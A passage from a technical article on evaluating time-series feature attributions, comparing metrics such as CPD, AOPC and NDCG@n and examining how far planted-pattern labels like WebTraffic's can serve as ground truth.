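If the output only falls, CPD equals the total fall over the first K removals, regardless of their order. After five removals, orderings A and B have both taken the original ten-point model's logit from 4 to 0, so both get a CPD of 0.96, although B starts with two points that the model never uses. AOPC separates them, with 3.6 for A and 2.0 for B. CPD also separates them after two removals, with 0.96 for A and 0 for B. The example supports Jang and colleagues' recommendation to vary K.

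When the output moves in both directions, the CPD depends on the order of removal, but it can be higher for a wrong order than for the correct one. In the cancelling model, removing points in the order 4, 5, 7 gives logits of 0, −2, 2 and 0 and a CPD of 3.05. The correct order, 5, 4, 7, gives a CPD of 1.93. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between supporting and opposing points inflates the score, and ask users not to exploit the signs in this way.

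CPD also counts changes that the fill value creates. For the model whose logit is the total size of all changes between neighbouring points, overwriting the plateau with zeros from left to right keeps the logit at 4 until the last point, when it falls to 0. The absolute steps add up to 4. In the order 5, 4, 6, 7, the first removal leaves a gap in the plateau and raises the logit to 8, and the second removes the gap and returns the logit to 4. With the final fall to 0, the steps add up to 12. Neither CPD nor CPP subtracts a random baseline to account for such disturbances.

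The fill value also affects how the methods compare. When 10% of the points on MIMIC-III were replaced with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, integrated gradients 0.549 and GradSHAP 0.522. When they were replaced with averages, TIMING and GradSHAP both scored 0.250 and integrated gradients 0.243. These differences are smaller than the standard error of 0.015, so TIMING's advantage disappeared.

CPD uses probabilities, so it avoids the unlimited scale of logits, but it still depends on how much removal changes a model's probabilities. On MIMIC-III, integrated gradients scored 0.103 for a transformer, 0.342 for a recurrent network and 0.925 for a convolutional network. CPD, like AOPC, is therefore better suited to comparing attributions of one model than to comparing models.

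Duplicates also remain a problem for CPD. In the larger-of-two model, an attribution that finds only one copy scores 0 on both CPD and AOPC.

### Orderings chosen to maximise the metric

If a metric measured the quality of an ordering, the best attribution would be the ordering that maximises it. Zhou and Shah used beam search to find orderings that maximise AOPC minus the corresponding average gap for insertion, for a language model that classifies film reviews averaging 19 words. The resulting orderings scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method they tested, and 0.006 for random orderings.

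The authors thought such orderings might exploit the metric, but found little sign of it. The orderings also did well on most other removal metrics, and still did well when noise was added to the ranks. The authors then assigned labels at random and planted words that revealed the label, so that an accurate model had to use them. The search found every planted word when there was one per review. When the label was revealed by common words changed throughout the text, the search found 60% of them, slightly fewer than the 65% SHAP found.

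More recent work trains a second network to produce high-scoring orderings directly. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. It ranks regions instead of single pixels during training, partly to stop the network from finding pixel-level shortcuts.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents a similar method for images, called Ra-NEM. During training, it keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy, and adjusts the ranking to keep the probability of the predicted class high. Once trained, it ranks the pixels of a new image in about four milliseconds. On 1,000 images and four classifiers, its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for the widely used RISE. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older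 convolutional network. Møller and colleagues suggest that it sometimes fails because it predicts a ranking without checking it against the classifier's output for that image.

Ra-NEM's score also depended on the fill. For one classifier, it ranged from 0.261 with blurring to 0.466 with zeros, although Ra-NEM outperformed RISE and integrated gradients with all three fills tested. Ra-NEM was trained with the same types of fill, so the test does not measure how well it would do with an unfamiliar one.

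Møller and colleagues prove that an ordering with the largest insertion area contains the best set of points of every size, if each best set includes all the smaller ones. Interactions can break this condition. For example, if the logit is min(x4, x7) + x5/2, the best single point to keep may be 5, while the best pair is 4 and 7. They call the condition arguably unrealistic for many real models, but their method can run without it.

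### What a high score then shows

A high score shows that the chosen points control the output when the evaluator replaces the others with a particular fill, but not that the model processes the altered input as it does the original. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested this by optimising insertion for each image. On VGG16, their orderings had an insertion area of 0.729, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method.

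For each original image, they then switched off the network's internal channels that contributed most to the prediction until its probability had halved, and repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised orderings kept about 80% of their score, compared with 36–46% for the existing methods reported. Switching off the same number of random channels left almost the whole score intact for every method. The optimised orderings evidently produced the same output through other routes in the network.

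In another test, Zhang and McMillan ran the optimiser on completely black images and asked for a particular class. In at least 92.8% of cases, the pattern of replaced pixels alone made the model predict that class. Another warning sign was that the orderings with the best insertion scores did worse on deletion than almost every other method. Zhang and McMillan largely prevented the problem by blocking optimisation steps that moved the network's internal activations away from their original values. This lowered the insertion area on VGG16 to between 0.489 and 0.566, which still matched or exceeded the best existing method.

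These results seem to contradict Zhou and Shah's, but an optimiser has far more freedom with an image's roughly 50,000 pixels than with 19 words. A series of 1,008 time points is between the two in size, and neither experiment used time series. Zhang and McMillan also caution that their internal measure can be used to rank methods but not to prove that any of them is faithful, partly because switching off channels may itself create unnatural states.

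An ordering optimised for one metric therefore needs a test that the optimisation did not use, such as a new fill value or the opposite removal direction. The black-image test can also be adapted to time series by running the optimiser on a flat series. If choosing which points to overwrite is enough to make the model predict the class, a high score on real series may come from the shape of the overwritten area rather than from the values the ordering selected.

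## Normalised discounted cumulative gain over time points

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@n) compares an importance ordering with the time points that a dataset labels as carrying information about the class. It equals 1 when the n labelled points fill the first n places in the ordering. Unlike every score described so far, it does not require running the model on altered series, so it does not depend on how the evaluator removes points. However, because the model is never run, an ordering gets the same score whichever model it is meant to explain.

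### From ranked documents to ranked time points

The metric comes from research on search engines. In 2002, Järvelin and Kekäläinen objected in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* that standard tests gave a search method as much credit for finding a marginally relevant document as for a highly relevant one. In one widely used test collection, a document counted as relevant if it contained even one sentence on the topic.

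They graded documents from 0 to 3 instead, which turns a search result into a list of grades such as 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Gain: add up the grades. The ten documents in the example give 16.
2. Discount: before adding, divide each grade from the second place onwards by the base-2 logarithm of its place. The total falls to 9.61.
3. Normalisation: divide by the total for the best possible ordering. If the ideal list starts 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, its total is 11.83 and the score is 0.81.

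The discount reflects the fact that users are less likely to reach documents further down a list of search results. Järvelin and Kekäläinen considered dividing by rank too steep a discount for a patient user. With division by the base-2 logarithm of the rank, a document at rank 1,024 still counts for a tenth of its grade.

*Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (Le and Smola, 2008) divides each gain by the logarithm of one plus its place. The second place therefore counts for less than the first, whereas in the original version the two count equally because the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. The base of the logarithm also no longer affects the score, because it cancels when the total is divided by the ideal total.

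The evaluation of MILLET uses this second form, but the original reason for a discount applies less well to time series. People read search results from top to bottom, whereas they usually see an attribution as a coloured band along the whole series. Early and colleagues justify the discount only as a way to reward attributions that rank labelled points higher, which many weightings other than the logarithm would also do.

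### The score for a labelled series

For a series with n labelled points, the metric is

NDCG@n = (1/IDCG) × [rel(1)/log₂(2) + rel(2)/log₂(3) + … + rel(n)/log₂(n + 1)],

where rel(j) is 1 if the point in place j is labelled and 0 if it is not. IDCG, the ideal discounted cumulative gain, is the value of the sum in square brackets when all n places hold labelled points. In the ten-point example, n is 4.

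| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total | NDCG@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.431 | 2.562 | – |
| Ordering A | 4 (labelled) | 7 (labelled) | 1 | 2 | 1.631 | 0.637 |
| Ordering B | 5 (labelled) | 6 (labelled) | 4 (labelled) | 7 (labelled) | 2.562 | 1 |

Ordering B gets a perfect score although the model never uses its first two points. Ordering A starts with the two labelled points that raise the logit, but it loses more than a third of the maximum score because it leaves out the two labelled points that have no effect.

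Labels of 1 and 0 also bring back the problem that Järvelin and Kekäläinen wanted to solve, since every point labelled 1 earns the same credit however much evidence it carries. The formula would accept graded labels, which in a synthetic dataset could, for instance, reflect how far the inserted pattern changed each value.

### Points that count against the class

Early and colleagues introduced the metric for multiple-instance learning in 2022 with three levels of relevance: 1 for items that support the class, 0 for neutral items and −1 for items that count against it. The version for MILLET keeps only 1 and 0.

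Suppose points 9 and 10 of the ten-point series carried the pattern of a rival class. The table compares two orderings, one that starts with these points and one that starts with two neutral points.

| Ordering | NDCG@4 with −1 | NDCG@4 without −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 4, 5 | −0.27 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Without negative relevance, mistaking evidence against the class for evidence in favour lowers the score no more than highlighting an irrelevant stretch. On the kitchen-appliance data, for example, an attribution for "washing machine" could rank the tumble-dryer spikes first and score no lower than one that ranked idle periods first.

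The loss is small on WebTraffic if the evaluator scores attributions only for the true class, because each series contains at most one inserted pattern. It would be larger on recordings that mix patterns from several classes. Restoring the −1 requires labels for the rival patterns too. The signed version still counts only the first n places, so an attribution that puts opposing items just after place n scores the same as the ideal ordering that Early and colleagues describe, which puts them last.

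### The chance level

A random ordering does not score 0. In a series of t points, n of them labelled, each place has a probability of n/t of holding a labelled point. The expected total is therefore n/t times the sum of all the weights, and that sum is the IDCG. Dividing by the IDCG leaves

expected NDCG@n of a random ordering = n/t.

For the ten-point series, this is 0.4. The scores of individual random orderings vary widely in such a short series, and about one in six is at least as high as the score of ordering A.

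The chance level also differs between series in the same dataset. Eight of WebTraffic's classes have a pattern of 36 to 288 points at a random position in a series of 1,008, so the chance level ranges from 0.04 to 0.29. In the Spikes class, each point becomes a spike with 1% probability, so the chance level is about 0.01. The average over these nine classes is about 0.14.

Rehman and Mondal base their claims about explanation quality on NDCG@n, partly because, unlike AOPCR, it always lies between 0 and 1. But a score of 0.25 is worse than chance for the longest WebTraffic patterns and far better than chance for the spikes.

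De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, correct for a similar problem in biology. Their benchmark asks language models to rank the genes that most affect cells in a laboratory experiment, and some experiments have many more such genes than others. They adjust the score as follows:

adjusted NDCG = (NDCG − chance) / (1 − chance).

After this adjustment, a random ordering scores 0 on average and an ideal one scores 1. Ordering A drops from 0.637 to 0.394, while B stays at 1. A WebTraffic series with a raw score of 0.5 has an adjusted score of 0.30 if its pattern has 288 points and 0.48 if it has 36. Early and colleagues' formulas for both versions of NDCG@n don't include this adjustment, so equally good attributions get a higher average raw score on a dataset with longer patterns.

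The main text of *AssayBench* allows negative adjusted scores, but its appendix sets them to 0, which would undo part of the correction. In the ten-point example, random orderings would average 0.15 instead of 0, because negative scores could no longer offset positive ones.

NDCG@n is also undefined for a series with no labelled points, because the formula then divides 0 by 0. This affects a tenth of WebTraffic's series, which belong to a class with no inserted pattern. De Brouwer and colleagues set the score to 0 in such cases. Under that rule, even a perfect attribution would average only 0.9 on WebTraffic, so it is better to exclude these series and report the exclusion.

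### Incomplete labels

In some datasets, not every item has a label. Early and colleagues (2022) used one such dataset, of tissue images cut into patches, and calculated NDCG@n from the labelled patches alone. A heartbeat trace that a doctor has only partly annotated would need similar treatment.

The score depends on when the evaluator drops the unassessed points. De Brouwer and colleagues cut the ranking at a fixed length before dropping unassessed genes, so lower-ranked genes do not move up to fill the gaps. Suppose nobody has assessed point 1 of the ten-point series, and an attribution orders the points 1, 4, 5, 6, 7. Cutting at four places and then dropping point 1 leaves three labelled points and a score of 0.83. Dropping point 1 before the cut leaves four labelled points and a score of 1. When annotations are incomplete, dropping unassessed points first seems fairer, because the attribution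 has made no known mistake.

### What the score leaves out

NDCG@n does not depend on how the labelled points are ordered relative to each other. Any ranking whose top four points are 4, 5, 6 and 7 scores 1, whether the edges of the plateau come before or after its middle. The metric therefore cannot show which part of a pattern mattered most to the model.

The score also does not depend on anything after place n. Ordering A would score 0.637 whether points 5 and 6 came fifth and sixth or ninth and tenth. An evaluator could extend the sum to the whole series, but the logarithm reduces the weights so slowly that good and bad orderings would get similar scores. In the ten-point example, the worst possible ordering would then score 0.48 and a random one 0.71 on average.

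The cut-off also depends on information that a user would not have, because the evaluator sets it to the number of points that carry the class. Someone reading an attribution for a new series has to decide where the evidence ends, and a high NDCG@n does not show that the scores make this clear. Le and Smola note that in web search the cut-off is typically 10, the number of results on the first page, regardless of how many documents are relevant.

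Normalised discounted cumulative gain gives no credit for near misses. If a spike is the only labelled point and the attribution ranks its neighbour first, the score is 0, the same as if it had ranked a point at the other end of the series first. This matters for convolutional networks, which mix neighbouring points. On WebTraffic's Spikes class, Early and colleagues found that their most accurate model highlights the regions around the spikes. An attribution that gave the same high score to ten well-separated spikes and both neighbours of each would score only 0.33 on average if the software broke ties at random.

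Ties can also change the result for a sparse attribution, which gives most points a score of zero. Ordering A has points 1 and 2 in its top four only because the software broke an eight-way tie by position. If the software had put points 5 and 6 there instead, the same attribution would score 1 rather than 0.637. The average over all ways of breaking the tie is 0.73. An evaluator can calculate this average directly by giving each tied point the average relevance of its group, which is 2/8 here because two of the eight tied points are labelled. The score then doesn't depend on the software's sorting rule.

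### Precision, recall and mean rank

Several other metrics compare an ordering with labelled points. The simplest is precision@n, the share of the first n places that hold labelled points. Le and Smola write both precision@n and NDCG@n as a sum of gains multiplied by place weights. The two differ mainly in these weights, and precision@n weights the first n places equally. Mean rank is the average place of the labelled points, so lower is better. The table compares these metrics for four orderings, with the remaining points listed by position.

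| Ordering | NDCG@4 | Adjusted NDCG@4 | Precision@4 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 7, 1, 2, 3) | 0.637 | 0.394 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| B (5, 6, 4, 7, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4, 7, 3, 8, 1 | 0.637 | 0.394 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3, 8, 4, 7, 1 | 0.363 | −0.061 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Random, on average | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

Precision@4 is the same for the last two named orderings, although one starts with labelled points and the other with unlabelled ones, but NDCG@4 gives them different scores. This advantage shrinks for long patterns, because the logarithmic discount changes more slowly at later ranks. With 50 labelled points, the first ten places carry 35% of the total weight, compared with 20% under precision@n, so the two metrics will often give similar results.

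Mean rank, as defined here, has no cut-off, and moving a labelled point down one place always raises it by the same amount. Early and colleagues describe it as effectively an unweighted version of NDCG@n, but that description fits precision@n better. Mean rank reflects how far beyond place n the labelled points fall, but a single badly placed point can dominate it. Järvelin and Kekäläinen make the same criticism of average search length, the equivalent measure for documents. If an attribution puts 49 of 50 labelled points in the first 49 places of a WebTraffic series and the last one in place 1,008, the mean rank rises from its ideal value of 25.5 to 44.7, while NDCG@50 falls only to 0.986.

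Other researchers use the areas under precision and recall curves. For each of a range of thresholds, the evaluator selects all points whose scores exceed the threshold, then calculates the share of selected points that are labelled (precision) and the share of labelled points that are selected (recall). For the scores behind ordering A, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, every threshold selects points 4 and 7. The area is 1 for precision and 0.5 for recall. These two areas are more informative than the single score of 0.637 because they show that every highlighted point is labelled and that the attribution misses half of the labelled points.

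Early and colleagues acknowledge that this separation would help in judging MILLET's sparse explanations. They reject the two areas mainly because they think the areas ignore the order of the time points. Areas calculated over thresholds do depend on that order. If an unlabelled point has the highest score, precision is low at every threshold that selects only that point.

A stronger objection is that the areas depend on the values of the scores as well as their ordering. Suppose ordering B comes from scores of 1 for points 5 and 6, 0.5 for points 4 and 7, and 0 elsewhere. The area under the recall curve is then 0.75. Squaring the scores changes the 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers the area to 0.625 without changing the ordering. NDCG@n does not depend on the score values in this way, so it is more suitable for comparing attribution methods whose scores have different scales. Precision and recall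 are better for finding out what kind of mistake an attribution contains.

### AOPC as a discounted gain

AOPC and NDCG@n look unrelated, since one measures the model's output and the other counts labels. But AOPC can also be written as a sum of gains multiplied by place weights. Suppose that removing a point always lowers the output by the same amount, whichever points are already gone, and let dⱼ be the effect of the point in place j. After k removals, the total drop is d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ. AOPC is the average of these totals over K steps. The effect d₁ appears in all K totals, d₂ in all but one, and dⱼ in K − j + 1 of them. Therefore

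AOPC = d₁ × K/K + d₂ × (K − 1)/K + … + d_K × 1/K.

With five removals, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Ordering A has effects of 2 in the first two places, which gives 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. Ordering B has the same effects in the third and fourth places, which gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Both sums match the AOPC values calculated from the perturbation curves.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen also proposed averaging the running total of gains up to a chosen rank. For undiscounted gains, this average has the same form as AOPC, with relevance grades in place of effects on a model. AOPC thus discounts gains linearly, while NDCG@n discounts them logarithmically.

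The metrics differ in both gain and discount, so the table varies them one at a time. It shows each ordering's total as a share of the best possible total, using five places for the linear discount and four for the logarithmic one.

| Gain | Linear discount | Logarithmic discount |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit | A: 1, B: 0.56 | A: 1, B: 0.57 |
| Label | A: 0.64, B: 1 | A: 0.64, B: 1 |

Changing the discount has little effect here, but changing the gain swaps the places of A and B. They swap because the labels and the model's effects differ, not because one metric puts more emphasis on the top of the ordering.

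The chance corrections correspond too: adjusted NDCG has the same form as AOPCR divided by the highest AOPCR that any ordering can achieve.

Time points don't always have fixed effects, because they can duplicate or cancel one another. The weighted sum remains exact if dⱼ is the fall that actually occurs at step j. In the model whose logit is the larger of x4 and x7, for example, removing point 4 and then point 7 gives falls of 0 and 2, and the correct AOPC is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. But each fall then depends on the points removed earlier, so finding the highest possible AOPC may require a search over orderings, whereas the ideal ranking for NDCG@n is always known because it puts the labelled points first.

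### Does AOPC weigh the whole ordering equally?

In their 2022 paper, Early and colleagues write that the two metrics differ in emphasis: NDCG@n favours the top of the ranking, while AOPC-R gives every part of it equal priority. The place weights contradict this if it means that every place counts the same. Their procedure removes items until one is left, so a bag of 30 items has 29 removals. The first place then has 29 times the weight of the 29th, and the last has no weight at all.

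The statement is correct in another sense. With fixed effects, swapping two neighbouring items changes AOPC by 1/29 of the difference between their effects, wherever in the ordering the swap occurs. For NDCG@n, the position matters a great deal. In the ten-point example, swapping a labelled point with an unlabelled one just below it costs

- 0.144 in places 1 and 2
- 0.051 in places 2 and 3
- 0.027 in places 3 and 4
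- 0.168 in places 4 and 5
- nothing further down.

The most expensive swap is the one across the cut-off, so NDCG@n does not simply put the most emphasis on the very top.

Early and colleagues tested their own attribution method, MILLI, on bags of handwritten digits. For one of their models, MILLI scored 0.947 on NDCG@n, well ahead of the 0.828 for a version of LIME, but the two methods were almost level on AOPC-R, at 0.190 and 0.189. Early and colleagues attribute this to the difference in weighting between the metrics, because MILLI orders the most important digits better than other methods do but the less important ones no better.

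Given the place weights, this is plausible, but the cut-off may matter more than any equal weighting. A bag contains about 30 digits, of which only two or three are key. Suppose two digits are labelled and an attribution ranks them first and third. Moving the third-ranked digit up one place raises NDCG@2 from 0.61 to 1. If the digit it displaces has no effect on the output, the same move raises AOPC by only 1/29 of the labelled digit's effect.

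Shortening the perturbation curve changes AOPC's weights again. MILLET's procedure removes ten blocks of 5% each, so the first 50 or so points of the ordering for a WebTraffic series each have a weight of 1, the next 50 have 0.9, and the second half has none. In the eight classes whose pattern is a continuous stretch, the average pattern is 162 points long. For a pattern of that length, almost half of AOPC's total weight falls on positions that NDCG@n does not include. If the evaluator stopped after removing 10% of the series, about 100 points, AOPC would cover fewer positions than NDCG@n does for such a pattern, and so would concentrate more on the start of the ordering.

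## Labelled discriminatory time points as ground truth

NDCG@n is computed without running the model, so it can measure faithfulness only if the labels match the time points the model uses. In the ten-point example they do not match, because the model ignores two of the four labelled points. In practice, how closely they match depends on where the labels come from and what else in the series a model can use.

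### Where the labels come from

People can mark time points by hand, as when a cardiologist marks the irregular beats in a set of heartbeat traces. Early and colleagues note that this takes a lot of time and expensive expertise, and would have to be repeated for every new dataset. The UCR archive has no such labels.

The alternative is to generate the series and insert a pattern at a known position. Baer and colleagues do this in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They fill 150 points with random noise and add a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. The position is random, so a model cannot learn the class from location alone. In each of their eight datasets, both classes contain the same type of pattern and differ only in its height or length.

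WebTraffic has more classes and a more realistic background. It is the only dataset on which Early et al. and Rehman and Mondal could calculate NDCG@n.

### How the WebTraffic generator works

Each series imitates a week of traffic on a streaming or shopping site, with one value every ten minutes, for a total of 1,008 points. The generator starts with a daily wave that peaks in the evening, adds random noise, and multiplies the result by a weekly wave that makes the weekend busier. Every series gets its own amplitude, level, phase and skew, drawn in the same way for all ten classes.

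The generator then inserts at most one pattern into each series, either spikes at about 1% of the points or one of eight other patterns in a random window of 36 to 288 points (six hours to two days). The training and test sets each contain 50 series per class.

| Class | What the generator does | Cues a model could use |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | no sign of any other class |
| Spikes | adds or subtracts a random amount (mean 3, standard deviation 2) at single points | difference from neighbouring points |
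| Flip | reverses the window in time | order of the values, jumps at the window's ends |
| Skew | moves the window's midpoint towards one end | stretched and compressed daily wave |
| Noise | adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 | more noise than elsewhere |
| Cutoff | sets the values close to a constant between 0 and 0.2 | low, flat values, a drop and a rise at the ends |
| Average | replaces the values with a moving average over 5 to 10 points | less noise than elsewhere |
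| Wander | adds or subtracts a trend that grows from 0 to between 2 and 3 | the slope, the jump at the end |
| Peak | raises the values along a bell-shaped curve | high values in the middle of the window |
| Trough | lowers the values along a bell-shaped curve | low values in the middle of the window |

The released code is a better source of settings for regenerating the data than Early and colleagues' description, which probably misprints the standard deviation of the background noise as 2 to 4. With noise that large, the Noise pattern would raise the total noise by only about 3% in a typical series, yet their model classifies at least 86% of the Noise series correctly.

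A random ordering scores 0.14 on average over the nine classes with labelled points, and 0.16 when Spikes is excluded. An attribution can beat these scores without any information about the model or the series, because the window must fit inside the series and so rarely covers points near the ends. An ordering that always starts in the middle and moves outwards has a labelled point in each of its first n places with a probability of about n/(t − n), where n is the number of labelled points and t is the length of the series. This averages 0.20 over the eight window classes. An ordering that moves inwards from both ends averages less than 0.05.

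NDCG@n is undefined for the None series, and neither Early and colleagues' definition nor Rehman and Mondal's covers them. Scoring them 0 would lower the chance level of NDCG@n from 0.14 to 0.13, and scoring them 1 would raise it to 0.23. One of Rehman and Mondal's models had an NDCG@n of 0.222 but an accuracy of only 0.100, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes. Scoring None as 1 would explain the 0.222, as would a network that responds to unusual stretches without having learned which class they belong to.

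### The argument for using labels

The case for treating labelled points as ground truth has four premises:

1. The labelled points carry the class.
2. No other points carry it.
3. An accurate model must therefore use the labelled points.
4. It uses all of them.

If these premises hold and the model does not use uninformative points, a faithful attribution ranks the labelled points first. WebTraffic is a favourable test because its background does not depend on the class, but even there most of the premises hold only partly.

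### Labelled points with little evidence

Some labelled points hardly differ from the background. About one spike in seven is smaller than 1, while the daily wave swings by 2 to 4. In the Wander class, the trend starts at zero, so it shifts the first tenth of the window by at most 0.3.

The effect is largest for Peak and Trough. Early and colleagues write that they multiply the window by a bell-shaped curve. Taken literally, this would reduce the ends of the window almost to zero. The multiplier is presumably 1 plus the curve, which would give the smooth transition they describe. The outer 40% of the window then changes by about 1% or less. An attribution that ranks the middle 60% of a 162-point window first and fills the remaining places with unlabelled points would score only 0.69, although the labelled points it leaves out are almost unchanged.

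In other classes, the evidence is in the window as a whole and not in any single point. Flip reverses the order of the values without changing them, so if the window has an odd number of points, the middle one keeps its value. Skew compresses one half of the window to between a half and a tenth of its length and stretches the other half. In the Average class, a single smoothed value looks like any other value, and the lack of noise is noticeable only across several values in a row.

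Graded labels would solve only part of this problem. Grading each point by how much the pattern changed its value would work for Peak, where the largest changes are also the clearest evidence, but not for Average, where the evidence is the smoothness of the result. A point that the moving average left unchanged belongs to the smooth stretch as much as one that it changed a lot.

### Unlabelled points that help the model

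To detect an unusually smooth stretch, a model needs an estimate of the series' normal noise level, which differs between series. Comparing a day with the other days helps the model detect that it runs backwards. Both comparisons use points outside the window, as the ten-point model does when it subtracts the unlabelled points 3 and 8 from the edges of the plateau.

Unlabelled points can also directly distinguish the classes. In half of Baer and colleagues' datasets, the classes differ only in the length of the pattern, which lasts 30 points in one class and 60 in the other. The points that show the shorter pattern has ended lie just outside the labelled window.

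Standardisation also spreads class information to the unlabelled points. Baer and colleagues and Rehman and Mondal rescale every series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the classes differ in the length of a level shift of height 2, added to noise with a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, the background averages −0.31 in series with the shorter shift and −0.57 in series with the longer one, because a longer shift raises the mean that is subtracted from every point. A model could then distinguish the classes using only the unlabelled points.

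### Suppressor variables

A point can also help a model without carrying any information about the class. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) describe such inputs, known in statistics as suppressor variables, in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. However, normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. The model therefore uses age, although age alone does not help predict the disease.

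*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses an example with two measurements. The first is the class signal plus a disturbance, x1 = z + η, and the second is the disturbance alone, x2 = η. Subtracting x2 from x1 recovers z exactly, so the model gives both measurements weights of the same size, even though x2 is unrelated to the class.

Often the second measurement is only correlated with the disturbance in the first. For that case, Haufe and colleagues derive the best linear model, in which the two weights have the ratio

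w2/w1 = −c × s1/s2,

where c is the correlation between the disturbances and s1 and s2 are their standard deviations. With the variances from their example (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The uninformative measurement gets slightly more weight than the informative one.

Sensor drift can turn time points into suppressors. Suppose each ten-point series has a random constant b added to all its values. Points 3 and 8 then equal b with or without a plateau. They carry no information about the class, so a dataset would be right not to label them. But the model needs them to remove b from points 4 and 7. An attribution that ranks points 4, 7, 3 and 8 first describes this model correctly but has an NDCG@4 of only 0.637.

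Haufe and colleagues would favour the labels as ground truth, because they argue that an attribution should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, a doctor cannot infer from a high score for age that age is related to the disease, and a high score for a protected attribute such as gender does not prove that the model discriminates by it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced a benchmark based on this definition of importance, and many popular attribution methods did poorly on it.

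This standard suits someone who wants to learn about the disease, but not an engineer who needs to know what the model will do if the sensor fails at point 3. It also differs from faithfulness as defined for the metrics here. It is hard to apply to classes such as Flip, because the criterion concerns single features and a single value from a reversed window is hardly associated with the class. *Scrutinizing XAI* leaves definitions for non-linear cases like this to future work.

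Haufe and colleagues list pixel flipping, the removal procedure behind AOPC, among the methods that give importance to suppressors. In the drift example, overwriting point 3 alone changes the logit, so point 3 counts as important in a removal test. A real change in the drift would move points 3 and 4 together and leave the logit unchanged.

### Models that use part of the pattern

An accurate model must use some feature that depends on the class, but it doesn't need to use every such feature. Early and colleagues regard their model's focus on the start and end of the Cutoff window as an insight into how it decides. This is plausible because the drop and the rise are enough to recognise a cutoff. Suppose an attribution ranks the first and last 20 points of a 162-point window in its top 40 places and orders all other points at random. It would score 0.45 even if the model used only those 40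 points.

The heatmap alone cannot confirm this reading, because the network might also use the middle of the window while its convolutional layers shift the attribution to the edges. The labels cannot distinguish the two cases either, since the score is 0.45 in both.

Baer and colleagues found a similar result for level shifts. Both of their networks classified every test series correctly when the shifts differed in length, but on average the attributions for the longer shift matched the labels barely better than chance. The researchers suspect that the attributions mark the points where the level changes, and acknowledge that a model may legitimately rely on such sparse markers.

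Spikes have the opposite problem, because the model uses more points than the dataset labels. A spike is a point that differs from its neighbours, so a model has to use the neighbours too. One version of SEA-Net does this explicitly in a separate branch, which subtracts from each value the average of five points, itself and the four around it. The spike, which is the only one of the five that is labelled, then has a weight of 0.8, and the other four each have a weight of −0.2.

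The same difficulty arises with graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and edges, such as molecules. A common benchmark plants a "house", a square with a triangle on top, in a larger graph and labels the whole house as the explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) points out that comparing an explanation with only one of several valid ones can make it look worse than it is.

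### Models that use something else

Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, criticised this use of planted patterns. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified. One is redundant evidence, as in the house example, and the others also apply to time series.

A network may detect evidence for only one class and output the other by default. An attribution then cannot find the default class's labelled pattern, because the network never uses it. In Baer and colleagues' two-class datasets, for example, a network could detect the longer pattern and output the shorter pattern's class whenever the longer one is absent. WebTraffic's None class partly protects against this, because a model that output Average by default, for instance, would misclassify the None series.

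A trivial explanation can score well without reflecting the model at all. On graphs, marking the nearest nodes may be enough. On WebTraffic, a program that marks any stretch where the daily pattern breaks would probably match the labels well, and it would get the same score for every model, including one that guesses.

A weak model can make a good attribution method look bad. Early and colleagues' model is 94% accurate overall but only 76% accurate on Peak, and it classifies most of the Peak series it gets wrong as None. For some of these, it still gives positive scores for Peak in the right place. Rehman and Mondal's definition ranks time points by their scores for the predicted class, so for these series it compares the evidence for None with the labels for Peak. A faithful attribution may well rank the peak last, since a peak is evidence against None. Evaluators can avoid this mismatch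 by scoring only correctly classified series.

The architecture can also bias a model towards the wrong time points. A convolutional filter needs values on both sides of each point, so the series has to be padded at both ends. The networks that Early and colleagues adapted padded it with zeros. In a series whose first value is 4, this creates a jump from 0 to 4 that is not in the data. Early and colleagues found that the zeros biased the models towards the start and end of the series, and they reduced this bias by repeating the boundary value instead.

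Labels alone could not have identified the cause, because an attribution that ranks the ends of the series first scores below chance on WebTraffic whether the attribution is wrong or the model responds to the padding. In the second case, the low score would penalise an attribution that correctly reveals the model's fault.

Shortcuts in recorded data have the same effect. Suppose a hospital records its sickest patients with a particular device that adds a faint hum between heartbeats. A model could learn to recognise the hum, while a cardiologist would label the abnormal beats. An attribution that highlights the hum would score low, even though it would give the developer a strong reason not to use the model.

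### Labels for channels as well as time points

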